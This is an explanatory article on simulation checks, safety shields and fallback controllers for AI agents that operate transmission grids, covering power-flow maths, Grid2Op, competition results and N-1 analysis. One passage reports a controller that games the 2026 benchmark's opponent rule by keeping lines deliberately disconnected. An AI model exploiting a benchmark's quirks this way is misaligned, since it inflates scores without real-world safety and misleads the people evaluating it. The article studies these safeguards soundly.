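# Simulation Checks and Fallback Controllers for AI Agents on Power Grids

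## Power-grid agents and the simulation check

A transmission grid carries high-voltage electricity from power stations to towns and factories. Control-room engineers at the transmission system operator, the company that runs the grid, watch it around the clock and step in when a line is overloaded. Since about 2019, researchers have built AI agents to do the same job. These programs read the state of the grid every few minutes and decide what to change, if anything. Some learn by trial and error in a simulator (reinforcement learning), while others search through lists of actions or solve an optimisation problem. Most of the evidence about these agents comes from simulated grids.

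One wrong switching action can black out a region within seconds, so designers often add a safeguard that simulates each action the agent proposes before it reaches the grid. If the simulated grid breaks a limit, the safeguard blocks the action. It then either does nothing or hands the decision to a human operator or a simpler method, such as a fixed rule or a conventional controller.

### Why lines have limits

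Current heats a line, and a hot line expands and sags. The air beneath it is its insulation, so a line that sags too far can send an electric arc to whatever is below, and at higher currents the metal can melt. Replacing a melted line takes weeks and can cost several million euros, according to Lerousseau (2018), in *Design and implementation of an environment*. Each line therefore has a thermal limit, and protection equipment disconnects a line that goes too far above it. The line loading, written ρ, is the flow on the line divided by that limit:

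ρ = I / Iₗᵢₘ

where I is the current and Iₗᵢₘ the highest current the line may carry continuously. Above 1 the line is overloaded. The highest loading anywhere on the grid, ρₘₐₓ, is the number that grid agents watch most closely.

The laws of physics determine how much power flows on each line, given how much each generator produces, how much each customer draws and how the network is connected, so nobody can send power down a chosen line. A power-flow calculation works out the resulting voltages and line flows. The full version, for alternating current (AC), is a set of nonlinear equations that a computer solves by repeated approximation. A faster version, the "DC approximation", ignores losses, takes all voltages to be close to their nominal values and assumes small differences in phase between neighbouring points. These assumptions make the equations linear but the results less accurate.

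Under the DC approximation the effect of losing a line is a short sum. If line e disconnects while carrying a flow fₑ, the flow on another line k becomes

f′ₖ = fₖ + Lₖₑ · fₑ

where Lₖₑ, which depends only on the network, is the share of e's flow that moves onto k. Suppose k carries 80 megawatts against a limit of 100, e carries 60, and half of e's flow moves onto k. Losing e puts 110 megawatts on k, a loading of 1.1. If k then disconnects too, its 110 megawatts must find a way through a network that is already two lines short. Engineers call a run of such failures a cascade, and most of the agent's work is to stop one from starting.

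### What an operator or an agent can change

At a substation, lines, generators and loads connect to metal bars called busbars. If a substation has two busbars, operators can move each element from one to the other, or join the bars so that they act as one. Such a change is called a topology action, and it alters the paths open to the power without changing anyone's production or consumption. Line switching takes a whole line out of service or brings it back. Redispatch lowers the output of some generators and raises that of others so that the total still matches demand. Newer test grids also let the agent cut back wind and solar output, or charge and discharge storage.

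Topology actions cost almost nothing, whereas redispatch requires the grid operator to pay power stations it does not own. Lerousseau found that most manual interventions at RTE, the French operator, were changes at substations. The difficulty is that there are so many possible actions. A substation with d connected elements and two busbars allows 2ᵈ assignments, half of them mirror images of the other half, so one large substation can account for most of the actions on a grid. In *Managing power grids through topology actions* (2023), Lehna, Viebahn and colleagues counted 66,918 topology actions on a test grid of 59 lines, more than 97% of them at a single substation.

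The effect of a topology action is also hard to guess, even for professionals. On the evening of 4 November 2006, the German operator E.ON Netz switched off a double 380-kilovolt line so that a ship could travel down the river Ems. Power shifted to other lines, and half an hour later the line between the Landesbergen and Wehrendorf substations passed its warning level of 1,795 amperes. The dispatchers, short of time, joined two busbars at Landesbergen without running a power-flow calculation. They expected the current to fall by about 80 amperes. The *Interim Report* (2006) by UCTE, the association of continental European grid operators, includes later simulations showing that the switching raised it by 67 amperes. The line disconnected two seconds after the switching. About 18 seconds after the switching, the European grid had split into three parts, and more than 15 million households lost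 power.

A calculation beforehand would have shown the current rising instead of falling. Whether it would also have predicted the disconnection depends on which limit the dispatchers used. The protection was set to trip at 2,100 amperes at the Wehrendorf end and 3,000 at the Landesbergen end. E.ON Netz told the investigators that its dispatchers did not know the lower setting. RWE, which operated the Wehrendorf end, replied that it had passed the figure on.

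UCTE's *Final Report* named two main causes: poor coordination between operators, and a grid that no longer met the N-1 criterion. A grid meets this criterion if it would stay within its limits after losing any one element, such as a line or a generator, which is a stricter standard than having no overloads. The rule is now part of European law, and the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017) requires each operator to simulate a list of possible losses by computer. A grid in the "normal" state is within its limits now and would be after any listed loss, once operators had used the available remedies. In the "alert" state, it is within its limits now, but the remedies would be insufficient for at least one listed loss. By these definitions, E.ON Netz's grid was in the alert state or worse when its dispatchers switched the busbars. UCTE's recommendations included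 regular numerical simulation of remedial actions, which amounts to a simulation check on human operators.

### Grid2Op

Researchers cannot try out half-trained agents on a live grid, so most use Grid2Op, an open-source Python package that RTE created. It plays through recorded or generated histories of demand, production and maintenance, accepts an action at each step, and runs a power-flow calculation to find the next state. In the competitions, a step is five minutes and a scenario usually lasts a week, or 2,016 steps. The agent receives the state of the whole grid at each step and short-term forecasts, but no warning of sudden faults.

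The rules imitate protection equipment and the limits of a control room. Each line has a counter of consecutive steps above its thermal limit, which resets to zero when the loading drops to 1 or below. With the default values in Grid2Op's *Parameters*, a line can stay above its limit for two consecutive steps, and Grid2Op disconnects it on the third. An agent therefore has about two decisions to relieve an overload after first seeing it. Grid2Op disconnects a line far above its limit immediately, regardless of the counter. After a forced disconnection, the line stays disconnected for at least ten steps, or 50 minutes.

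By default, agents may reconfigure one substation and switch one line per step. Competition organisers add a cooldown, typically three steps, before an agent may act on the same line or substation again. The cooldown makes checking an action beforehand more valuable, because an agent that splits a substation wrongly cannot reverse the split for 15 minutes, and an overloaded line may have disconnected by then.

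The scenario ends early, in a "game over", if any customer loses supply or if the power-flow equations have no solution, which is how the simulator represents a grid collapse. Leaving out partial blackouts and recovery simplifies scoring, but real operators have to restore supply, which took European operators just under two hours on 4 November 2006.

These rules vary between test grids. The 2026 competition grid tolerates three overloaded steps instead of two, disconnects a line immediately at twice its limit, and allows one substation change and one line change in each of three regions. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) gives the full rules for that grid, which has 118 buses (electrical connection points), 186 lines and 62 generators. By comparison, the 2019 grid had 14 buses and 20 lines, and the French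 grid has more than 6,500 nodes and about 10,000 lines. *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022) covers the 2019 grid in its history of the early contests.

### The competitions and their score

RTE and its partners built Grid2Op for a series of contests called Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN), and their scoring has become the usual yardstick for grid agents. Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge*, set out the version from 2020. For each scenario the organisers add up the cost of running the grid and convert the total to a scale with four fixed points:

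- −100 for a blackout at the start
- 0 for the result of an agent that does nothing
- 80 for completing the scenario
- 100 for completing it and also cutting operating costs as far as the scale rewards

The final score is the average over all test scenarios (24 in 2020). Doing nothing means leaving every switch and setting alone, so an agent with a negative score made the grid fail sooner than it would have with no intervention.

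*Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* (2025) compares agents on the 2022 competition grid. The do-nothing agent lasted a median of 229 steps, about 19 hours. A "greedy" agent, which simulates the available actions whenever a line nears its limit and takes the one with the lowest predicted loading, lasted 1,014 steps, or three and a half days, and scored about 38. The best agent in the comparison lasted 1,263 steps and scored about 42.

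Very different agents can have the same average score of 40. One might complete half the scenarios and do no better than an idle agent in the rest, while another might fail late in every scenario. Marot and colleagues also found the scale harsh around zero, where surviving a few steps more or less could change an agent's score by up to 20 points. No team in 2020 earned any of the last 20 points, which were for cost, so scores from that year essentially measure survival. The 2026 formula gives 80% of the weight to operating cost, which includes the cost of a blackout, and 20% to the use of available renewable energy, so the same score means different things in the two years.

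A controller can also score higher by exploiting the benchmark's rules. Since 2020 some competition grids have included an "opponent", a routine that disconnects heavily loaded lines without warning. In the 2026 edition the opponent abandons an attack on a region if one of the lines it could target there is already out of service, a rule with no counterpart on a real grid. Krame Kadurha and colleagues built a controller that deliberately keeps one such line disconnected in each region. In their own runs the tactic cut attacks from 2,378 to 62 and raised completed scenarios from 679 to 706 out of 764. They state that the gain depends on the benchmark's rule, and that an attacker free to choose another target could exploit the disconnected lines.

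### The loop

Let oₜ be what the agent observes at step t: loadings, production, demand, switch positions and forecasts. The agent is a rule π that turns an observation into a proposed action,

aₜ = π(oₜ).

The component that checks the proposal is the shield. It passes the proposal to a simulator Γ, which predicts the state of the grid one step later,

ôₜ₊₁ = Γ(oₜ, aₜ).

The hat marks a prediction. The shield then tests the predicted state against a set S of acceptable states. A simple choice of S requires that the power-flow equations have a solution, that no customer loses supply and that ρₘₐₓ is at most 1. The action that reaches the grid is

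uₜ = aₜ if ôₜ₊₁ is in S, and uₜ = φ(oₜ) otherwise,

where φ is the fallback. If the agent proposes splitting a substation and the simulator predicts a loading of 1.06 on some line, the split never happens and φ decides. In the plainest design φ always returns the do-nothing action. The real grid then moves to oₜ₊₁, which depends on uₜ but also on the demand, wind and faults that actually occur, so it need not match any prediction.

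Designers vary the test. When a grid is already overloaded, there may be no action that brings every line's loading below 1, and the shield may then accept any proposal that does better than doing nothing. Many designs also have an activation threshold, such as a loading of 0.9, below which the system leaves the grid unchanged without consulting the agent.

Grid operators study a switching action before they carry it out. The loop combines this practice with two ideas from computer science, simplex architecture and shielding. A simplex architecture pairs an unverified controller with a simpler, trusted one, and a decision module switches between them. In shielding, a separate component blocks any action by a learning agent that would break a stated safety rule.

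Competitors arrived at much the same arrangement by trial and error. In the 2020 contest, the ten best teams on each of the two tracks all simulated actions before taking them, including the teams whose agents had been trained by reinforcement learning. Marot and colleagues concluded that these teams did not fully trust the learned choice on its own. One runner-up used no learning, only simulations over an ordered list of 200 actions, so simulation accounts for some of the success that readers might attribute to the learned policies. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) describes a more recent design in which the agent trains without safety constraints in its reward and a separate shield enforces them when the agent acts.

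Results from the 2026 competition suggest that an optimiser that performs poorly alone can still be useful inside a controller that checks its proposals. OptimCVXPY, a published optimiser that chooses redispatch, curtailment and storage using the DC approximation, completed only 70 of Krame Kadurha and colleagues' 764 runs when it acted alone, while an agent that did nothing completed 152. Most of the optimiser's failures came from redispatch that the generators could not deliver. The full controller, which applies the optimiser's proposals only after a simulated check, completed 706 runs with the optimiser and 631 without it. The check cannot explain the whole difference, because the controller has many other parts.

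## Checking a proposed action with a power-flow simulation

The simulator Γ in the loop is a power-flow solver with some bookkeeping. The bookkeeping matters as much as the solver, because a shield that simulates the wrong demand or never checks whether the network has split will allow dangerous actions, however accurate its equations are.

### The steps of one check

The shield starts by copying the current state of the grid: the position of every switch, the output of every generator and the demand at every substation. In a control room, software estimates these values from many measurements. A Grid2Op agent usually receives exact values.

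The shield then applies the proposed action to the copy. Some proposals fail here, before any electrical calculation. *RestoreBench* (2026) is a benchmark in which language-model agents try to repair grid cases that a power-flow solver cannot solve. Its tool for these early tests rejects an action if the target does not exist or is out of service, if the action would change nothing or exceed the device's bounds, or if the same action has already failed in the same state. It also rejects a request to raise a generator's voltage when the generator has no capacity left to do so. In Grid2Op, the early tests cover the cooldowns and the number of substations and lines that an agent may change per step.

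Because the action will take effect over the next few minutes, the shield replaces the present demand and generation with forecasts for the next step. The solver then computes voltages and flows, and the shield tests the result. Any error in the forecasts carries over into these predicted values.

The first check is whether the AC solver converges, meaning that it gets its equations to balance. If it doesn't, the proposed grid may have no possible operating state, or the solver may have started from a poor guess. According to Grid2Op's *Observation*, a different starting point can also make the simulated outcome of an action differ from the actual one, especially on large grids. Rejecting the action whenever the solver fails is the cautious choice.

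Next the shield searches the network's connections for islands, parts of the network that the action has cut off from the rest. This search needs no electrical calculation. It is necessary even when the power flow converges, because an island with its own generator can have a valid solution.

The shield then compares the highest simulated loading, ρₘₐₓ, with 1, or with a lower figure if the designer wants a margin. The generators come last. Each has a maximum output pₘₐₓ and a ramp limit r, the most by which it can raise its output in one step, so a generator now producing p can add at most

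min(pₘₐₓ − p, r).

When an agent asks for more redispatch than the generators can deliver, Grid2Op carries out as much of it as it can. For example, a generator running at 98 megawatts with a maximum of 100 can add only 2, even if its ramp limit is 5. A shield should therefore compare the redispatch in the simulated grid with the one the agent proposed.

### The DC and AC equations

In the DC approximation, the only unknowns are the phase angles of the voltages. Let θᵢ be the angle at bus i and xᵢⱼ the reactance of the line between buses i and j, which measures how strongly the line opposes alternating current. The flow from i to j is

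fᵢⱼ = (θᵢ − θⱼ) / xᵢⱼ.

Power cannot pile up at a bus, so whatever enters must leave. If Pᵢ is the generation at bus i minus the demand there, then

Pᵢ = Σⱼ (θᵢ − θⱼ) / xᵢⱼ,

where the sum runs over the buses that share a line with i. Writing one such equation per bus gives a linear system, P = B′θ, in which the matrix B′ depends only on the lines in service. The solver sets one angle to zero as a reference, finds the others and reads off the flows.

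*Lecture Notes on Optimal Power Flow (OPF)* (2018) derives these equations from the AC ones. A line without resistance carries (VᵢVⱼ / xᵢⱼ) sin(θᵢ − θⱼ), where Vᵢ and Vⱼ are the voltages at its ends. Setting both voltages to their nominal value of 1 and replacing the sine with the angle difference itself gives the DC formula. Replacing the sine introduces an error of about 0.5% at a difference of 10 degrees and almost 5% at 30 degrees. Ignoring resistance is reasonable for high-voltage transmission lines but less so for distribution grids, the lower-voltage networks that supply customers, where resistance can be as large as reactance.

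The full AC equations keep everything that the DC version drops:

Pᵢ = Vᵢ Σⱼ Vⱼ [Gᵢⱼ cos(θᵢ − θⱼ) + Bᵢⱼ sin(θᵢ − θⱼ)]

Qᵢ = Vᵢ Σⱼ Vⱼ [Gᵢⱼ sin(θᵢ − θⱼ) − Bᵢⱼ cos(θᵢ − θⱼ)]

Gᵢⱼ and Bᵢⱼ are calculated from the resistance and reactance of the lines, and the sums include bus i itself. Qᵢ is reactive power, which moves back and forth in every cycle without delivering energy. It still uses line capacity and largely determines the voltages. Solving both sets of equations gives voltages, losses and currents in amperes, which the DC version does not provide.

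The currents matter because thermal limits are limits on current. Suppose a DC calculation puts 97 megawatts on a line that can carry 100 at nominal voltage, a loading of 0.97. If the voltage at one end of the line is 5% low, carrying the same power takes about 5% more current there, and the true loading is 1.02. An AC check would therefore reject an action that a DC check would pass.

In return, the DC version is faster. Opening a line changes only four entries of B′, so a solver can correct an earlier solution instead of starting again. *Accelerated DC loadflow solver for topology optimization* (2025) uses such corrections to evaluate large batches of switching actions on graphics processors (GPUs).

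### An example with three buses

Three lines of equal impedance connect buses 1, 2 and 3 in a triangle. A power station at bus 1 sends 120 megawatts to a town at bus 3, and bus 2 has neither generation nor demand. Line 1-3 can carry 100 megawatts, and the other two lines can carry 60 each.

With θ₃ = 0 and a common reactance x, the equation for bus 2 gives θ₂ = θ₁/2. The equation for bus 1 is then 120 = (θ₁ − θ₂)/x + θ₁/x = 1.5 θ₁/x, so θ₁ = 80x and θ₂ = 40x. Line 1-3 carries 80 megawatts, and the path through bus 2 carries 40 because it has twice the reactance.

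Suppose an agent proposes opening line 1-2. The copy of the grid then has two lines, and the solver finds a solution. No bus becomes an island, since bus 2 is still connected to bus 3. But all 120 megawatts must now take line 1-3, which puts its loading at 1.20, so the check rejects the action. The table shows the result for every single-line opening, with loadings in brackets.

| Action | Line 1-3 | Line 1-2 | Line 2-3 | ρₘₐₓ |
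|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 80 MW (0.80) | 40 MW (0.67) | 40 MW (0.67) | 0.80 |
| Open line 1-2 | 120 MW (1.20) | open | 0 MW (0) | 1.20 |
| Open line 2-3 | 120 MW (1.20) | 0 MW (0) | open | 1.20 |
| Open line 1-3 | open | 120 MW (2.00) | 120 MW (2.00) | 2.00 |

The demand forecast can change whether an action passes the check. If demand at bus 3 were forecast to fall to 95 megawatts, opening line 1-2 would produce a loading of 0.95 and pass.

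### Simulating an action in Grid2Op

Grid2Op gives agents two ways to simulate a proposed action. One is the function obs.simulate, which applies the action to a forecast of the grid, usually five minutes ahead. It returns the predicted observation, the reward, a flag called "done" that marks the end of the scenario, and a record of any errors. A shield must check the predicted line loadings as well as the flag, because a single step with an overloaded line does not end a scenario. For example, "done" stays false when a line is loaded to 1.06 times its limit.

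If the test grid supplies forecasts for several steps, an agent can chain calls, simulating a second action on the predicted result of the first. It can also simulate one action three steps ahead, which runs a single power flow with the later forecast, without simulating the steps in between.

With the second function, get_simulator, the user supplies the generation and demand. According to Grid2Op's *Simulator*, it ignores time, so it leaves out cooldowns, the opponent and the automatic disconnection of overloaded lines. It is meant for testing an action under conditions worse than the forecast. An example in Grid2Op's *Model Based / Planning methods* raises demand and generation in small increments, up to 10%, and selects the action that keeps every line within its limit through the largest increase. The same function can remove a line to test whether the grid would keep running without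 it.

### A veto on one proposal

The simplest form of the check accepts or vetoes the agent's one proposed action. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, the shield looks one step ahead and vetoes any action for which it predicts a loading above 1. The paper presents safety under this shield as a hard invariant that holds no matter how poor the agent's policy is.

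Its own equations support a narrower claim. They make the next state of the grid depend on the current state, the action and a disturbance, which covers line faults and changes in demand or renewable output. The formula for the check omits the disturbance. The shield therefore keeps lines within their limits during a step if nothing unexpected happens, the simulator is accurate and a safe replacement action exists.

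*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes two places to put a shield. A "post-posed" shield sits after the agent, lets safe choices through and replaces unsafe ones. A "preemptive" shield sits before the agent and gives it a list of safe actions to choose from. The veto on a grid agent is a post-posed shield, but it doesn't check as far ahead as the paper's shields do, and its guarantee is weaker.

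Their water tank example shows why looking ahead matters. The tank holds 100 litres. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second, up to 1 litre per second flows out, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. Opening the valve at 95 litres breaks no limit in the next second, but three seconds of full inflow could raise the level to 101 litres. The shield therefore blocks the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres.

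Alshiekh and colleagues find such rules by treating safety as a game between the controller and its environment. An algorithm computes the "winning region", the set of states from which the controller can always obey the safety rules, whatever the environment does. The shield allows an action only if the action leads into that region. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that such a shield never permits a violation and blocks an action only if allowing it would let the environment cause one. Both proofs assume a simplified model of the environment that includes everything the real environment might do.

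Cooldowns on a grid work like the valve's three-second rule. In the three-bus example, opening line 1-2 is acceptable when forecast demand for the next step is 95 megawatts. If demand rises to 105 megawatts a step later, line 1-3 is overloaded, and the agent cannot close line 1-2 again until the three-step cooldown ends. A one-step check does not detect this overload in advance, but a shield that had solved the game would have kept line 1-2 closed.

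Solving the game is much harder for a grid than for the water tank, whose game has 602 states. A grid of 59 lines has 2⁵⁹ combinations of open and closed lines, about 6 × 10¹⁷, and busbars, demand and weather add more states. Simulating each proposal as it arrives avoids that computation but gives up the guarantee about later steps.

A shield that is active during training also affects what the agent learns. When the shield replaces an action, the designer can punish the agent for its original choice or give that choice the reward the replacement earned. Without punishment, unsafe proposals can remain part of the agent's best strategy, since the shield always corrects them. Punishment doesn't guarantee that they disappear, so Alshiekh and colleagues concluded that the shield has to stay in place after training in both cases.

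### Choosing among many candidates

A veto tests one action and, if that action fails, leaves the problem unsolved. A controller can instead use the same simulator to test many actions, discard those that break a limit, and choose among the rest. This filter resembles a preemptive shield, which also removes unsafe actions before the final choice.

The best-known example won both tracks of the 2020 Learning to Run a Power Network contest for a team from the Chinese technology company Baidu. One track, "robustness", had an opponent that disconnected lines, and the other, "adaptability", varied the share of renewable energy. Zhou, Zeng and colleagues (2021), in *Action Set Based Policy Optimization for Safe Power Grid Management*, describe the method. A neural network with four layers reads the state of the grid and assigns a probability to every available action. The controller takes the 100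 most probable, simulates each and drops those that break a rule. From the remaining set A it picks the action with the lowest simulated maximum loading:

aₜ = argmin over a in A of maxᵢ Iᵢ(a) / Iₗᵢₘ,ᵢ

where Iᵢ(a) is the current that the simulator predicts on line i after action a. Alshiekh and colleagues had proposed something close to this, a post-posed shield that receives a ranking of actions from the agent and takes the first safe one. Baidu's controller ignores the ranking once it has its 100 candidates, so a candidate in hundredth place can win.

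This arrangement rules out the usual gradient-based way of training a neural network, which calculates how a tiny change in each weight would change the result and adjusts the weights accordingly. Here a tiny change in an action's probability usually has no effect, because the same 100 actions go to the simulator and the same one scores best. The result can change only when an action enters or leaves the top 100, and then it changes abruptly. Gradient-based training would also need derivatives from the simulator, which may not be able to supply them.

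Zhou and colleagues turned to evolution strategies, which need only the final result of each attempt. The trainer makes n copies of the network and adds a different random noise vector εᵢ, scaled by σ, to the weights w of each. Every copy runs the grid with the simulation filter in place and earns a total reward rᵢ. The weights then move towards the noise that did well:

w ← w + α · (1 / nσ) Σᵢ rᵢ εᵢ

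where α sets the size of the step. The reward was simply how long the grid survived. The method needs a great deal of simulation: each update took 10,000 episodes and about an hour on 500 processors, and the agent reached its best performance after roughly a hundred updates.

Performance rose steadily with K, the number of candidate actions. With K = 1 the simulator has no influence on the choice, and the agent did about as well as earlier reinforcement-learning agents. The gain came partly from searching more actions and partly from networks learning to propose better candidates. When Zhou and colleagues tested all the trained networks with K = 100, those trained with larger sets still did better. A controller that simulates every action needs no network, but it would be far too slow on a grid with tens of thousands of actions.

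Baidu scored 59.26 on the robustness track, and the runner-up scored 46.89. On the adaptability track, Marot and colleagues, who organised the contest, report 51.06 for Baidu and 49.32 for the second-placed team. For each of the top five teams on that track, Zhou and colleagues report exactly half the score that Marot and colleagues give, so the ranking is the same.

Every leading team simulated its actions, so the contest cannot show how much simulation helped, but it does give some idea of the benefit of learning. The runner-up on the adaptability track, which used no learning, finished less than two points behind Baidu, and a team with a similar approach came fifth on the robustness track with 41.38. Huawei's team reported that, on the robustness track, its expert agent limited to 200 selected actions scored 40 to 45. A neural network trained to imitate that agent scored about 40, and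 reinforcement learning raised the network's score to close to 50. Baidu gained about 10 points from evolutionary training, which it introduced in the last days of the contest.

Marot and colleagues called validation by simulation a "must-have", but thought the best teams stood out by finding a robust set of actions and learning to plan sequences of them. Using simulation to check actions and learning to plan sequences makes sense, because the simulator predicted one step ahead while training rewarded survival over a whole scenario. More than a fifth of the Baidu agent's action sequences were two or three steps long.

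Simulating each extra candidate action takes time. The organisers gave each agent 30 minutes of computing, or about 37 milliseconds per five-minute step if that covered all 24 weekly scenarios. Teams saved time by cutting the list of possible actions to 1,000 or fewer and by doing nothing when no line was near its limit. *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) describes the same trade-off between safety and running time. Its agent acts only when the grid enters a hazardous state, and then uses a learned estimate of the overload risk after each action to select a few candidates.

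Another solution is to screen with DC and confirm with AC. *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (Westerbeck, Hilfrich and Witthaut, 2026) describes a planning tool that generates switching plans by random mutation and tests tens of thousands per second on a GPU. Before the search begins, a graph algorithm removes individual switching options that would create an island. The most promising and varied plans then go through a full AC calculation, and operators see only those that pass. The whole run takes under 15 minutes. German operators have about 45 minutes for this stage of planning and Belgian operators aim for less than 30, so both have time to review the proposals.

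Planners at two European grid operators are evaluating the tool, one of the few filters in this field to be evaluated outside benchmarks. Its test is less strict than a shield's. Westerbeck and colleagues accept plans that leave some lines overloaded, because redispatch follows at the next stage. They do not test short-circuit currents or dynamic stability (whether the generators stay synchronized after a disturbance), and rely on operators to study these where necessary.

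### Trying a whole plan in a sandbox

Some useful plans include a step that would fail the check on its own. In the three-bus example, opening line 1-2 fails, but a plan that also lowers the transfer from 120 to 95 megawatts passes with a final loading of 0.95. A controller can run the whole plan on a simulated copy of the grid, called a "sandbox", and check the outcome. If the plan fails, the controller restores the copy and tries another plan.

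The order of the steps still matters on the real grid, which has no rollback. Lowering the transfer first keeps every line within its limit throughout, but opening the line first puts 120 megawatts on line 1-3 until the power station responds. Both orders would pass a sandbox test that checks only the end state.

*Grid-Agent* (Zhang, Saber and colleagues, 2025) builds such a system from language models. A planner receives a description of the network and its violations (voltages outside their range, overloaded lines and disconnected buses). It lists commands to open or close switches, install and run batteries, or cut demand, in that order of preference. An executor tests that each command is valid and will not stop the power-flow solver from converging, then uses the solver to apply the commands to the copy. A validator then recalculates the grid's state. If violations remain, the planner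 tries again, but the validator first undoes any plan that made no improvement. The published pseudocode omits this rollback, so it is unclear how the system measures improvement when a plan fixes one violation and causes another.

The tests used three standard networks: a transmission grid of 30 buses, a European medium-voltage distribution grid of about 15, and a distribution grid of 69. Seven scenarios ranged from a few overloaded lines to 29 simultaneous violations, and in two of them a fault had cut off part of the network. Success meant removing every violation. Zhang and colleagues tried six language models as the planner:

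| Planner | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 63% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 44% |

The solver and the validation procedure were the same in every run, so the differences between runs come from the planners. Even with a sandbox to block bad plans, the planner has to produce a good one.

The perfect scores are weak evidence of how the system would perform on a working transmission grid. The networks are small, and the planner can place batteries at buses that had none. No control room can do that in the minutes before a line trips. Zhang and colleagues call the system exploratory and leave a comparison with conventional optimisers to later work.

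*LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (Rojas, Albassam and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a language model should never report a number unless a trusted solver produced it and it passed an explicit test. Under this rule, a system that runs out of permitted retries has to report failure instead of presenting an unverified repair. The paper applies the rule to GridDebugAgent, a newer system that diagnoses and repairs grids after a fault. GridDebugAgent repaired 17 of 39 cases and reduced the total number of violations by 52.3%. Its success rate is lower than Grid-Agent's, but the two systems were tested on different cases, so the rates are not directly comparable.

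## Checking that the grid would survive the loss of a line

The one-step check covers only the case in which nothing breaks. Bad weather, an equipment failure or, in the competitions, the opponent can disconnect a line at any moment. The power it was carrying shifts to other lines before an agent or operator can react, so an action can pass the check and still leave the grid in a state where a single fault would cause a collapse.

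In the three-bus network, sending 120 megawatts from bus 1 to the town at bus 3 produces a highest loading of 0.80, which passes the check. If line 1-3 then fails, all 120 megawatts must go through bus 2, over two lines that can carry 60 each. Both lines are then at twice their limit, and the town loses its supply when either disconnects. If a generator at bus 3 produces 60 megawatts, only 60 need to come from bus 1, and losing line 1-3 leaves the other two lines exactly at their limit.

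Even with that generator running, the agent can make the grid fragile. If it opens line 1-2, line 1-3 carries 60 megawatts at a loading of 0.60, so the action passes the one-step check. But line 1-3 is now the only link between the power station and the town. If that line fails, the town has 60 megawatts of generation for 120 megawatts of demand.

| State of the grid | Highest loading now | Highest loading after losing line 1-3 |
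|---|---|---|
| 120 MW from bus 1 | 0.80 | 2.00 |
| 60 MW from bus 1, 60 MW generated at bus 3 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| The same, with line 1-2 open | 0.60 | Town is 60 MW short |

Protecting the grid against the loss of a line means leaving some capacity unused. With every line in service, the network can carry 150 megawatts from bus 1 to bus 3 before line 1-3 reaches its limit. For the network to survive the loss of that line, the transfer must stay at or below 60 megawatts, and the generator at bus 3 must supply the rest even if its power costs more.

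### Simulating every action with every line removed

Lehna and colleagues published a search for topology actions that would hold up after such a loss. It combines one candidate action with the disconnection of one line from a list, simulates the two together, and records the highest loading anywhere on the grid. After repeating this for every line on the list, it keeps the worst figure for that candidate and moves on to the next. The best action is the one with the lowest worst figure:

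a* = argmin over a in A of max over e in E of maxₖ ρ̂ₖ(a, e)

Here A is the set of candidate actions, E is the list of lines that might fail, and ρ̂ₖ(a, e) is the predicted loading of line k after action a and the loss of line e. The innermost maximum runs over every line on the grid, including those not in E.

An example in Grid2Op's documentation applies the same test to a single action. It disconnects each line in turn and checks whether the power flow has no solution or any loading exceeds 1. The simulator in this example does not disconnect overloaded lines, so it shows the grid just after the loss but not any cascade that follows. A loading of 1.2 fails the test even if the agent could have relieved the overload in time. European law is more lenient on this point because it allows for the operator's remedies. However, it also covers the loss of generators, while the grid agents described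 here check only lines.

The number of simulations needed is the number of candidate actions multiplied by the number of lines. The 2020 grid has 66,918 topology actions and 59 lines, so one decision would take 3,948,162 simulations. *Teacher*, part of the documentation for Lehna's CurriculumAgent code, describes even one simulation per action as infeasible while the agent is running.

Lehna and colleagues therefore ran the search beforehand. Their program, the N-1 Teacher, collected 300 actions, which they added to an existing list of 208. During operation, their rule-based agent tries the 300 actions first, using ordinary one-step simulations. These actions were robust in earlier simulations, but the agent does not check whether the present grid would survive the loss of a line after it takes one of them.

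### Outage distribution factors

Many of these simulations differ by only one missing line, so a solver can reuse most of its work. For the DC equations, it can do this with line outage distribution factors, the numbers Lₖₑ that give the share of a lost line's flow that moves onto each remaining line.

To calculate them, let Φₖᵢ be the change in the flow on line k when one extra megawatt enters the grid at bus i and leaves at a fixed reference bus. One extra megawatt sent from bus i to bus j then changes the flow on k by Φₖᵢ − Φₖⱼ. Suppose line e runs from i to j and carries fₑ. Instead of removing the line, the calculation adds an imaginary transfer of x megawatts from i to j, chosen so that e carries exactly that transfer. The rest of the network then behaves as if e were gone. The condition is

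fₑ + (Φₑᵢ − Φₑⱼ) x = x,

which gives x = fₑ / (1 − (Φₑᵢ − Φₑⱼ)). The flow on k changes by (Φₖᵢ − Φₖⱼ) x, so

Lₖₑ = (Φₖᵢ − Φₖⱼ) / (1 − (Φₑᵢ − Φₑⱼ)).

In the three-bus network, two thirds of any extra power sent from bus 1 to bus 3 flows over line 1-3, and one third goes through bus 2. For the loss of line 1-3, the factor for each of the other two lines is (1/3) / (1 − 2/3) = 1. Each line's flow becomes 40 + 1 × 80 = 120 megawatts, which matches the full calculation.

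If e is the only link between two parts of the grid, the denominator is zero and the factor is undefined. A shield has to recognise this case and treat the loss of e as splitting the grid.

Once a solver has the factors, each outage takes one multiplication and one addition per monitored line. But a topology action changes the factors, so the solver must update them for every candidate. The solver in *Accelerated DC loadflow solver for topology optimization* updates them by correcting the existing values. Its tests included a working grid model from Elia Group, which runs the Belgian grid and part of the German one. The model has 23,406 lines and transformers, with 1,595 outages to check. One GPU calculated about 48 million load flows per second, enough for some 30,000 complete N-1 analyses. The open-source solver pandapower reached about 2,000 load flows per second on 96 processor cores.

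Those speeds require batches of tens of thousands of load flows, which suits a planner comparing many topologies better than a shield checking one action. The DC results can also be wrong by up to 10%, so a plan that passes still needs an AC calculation.

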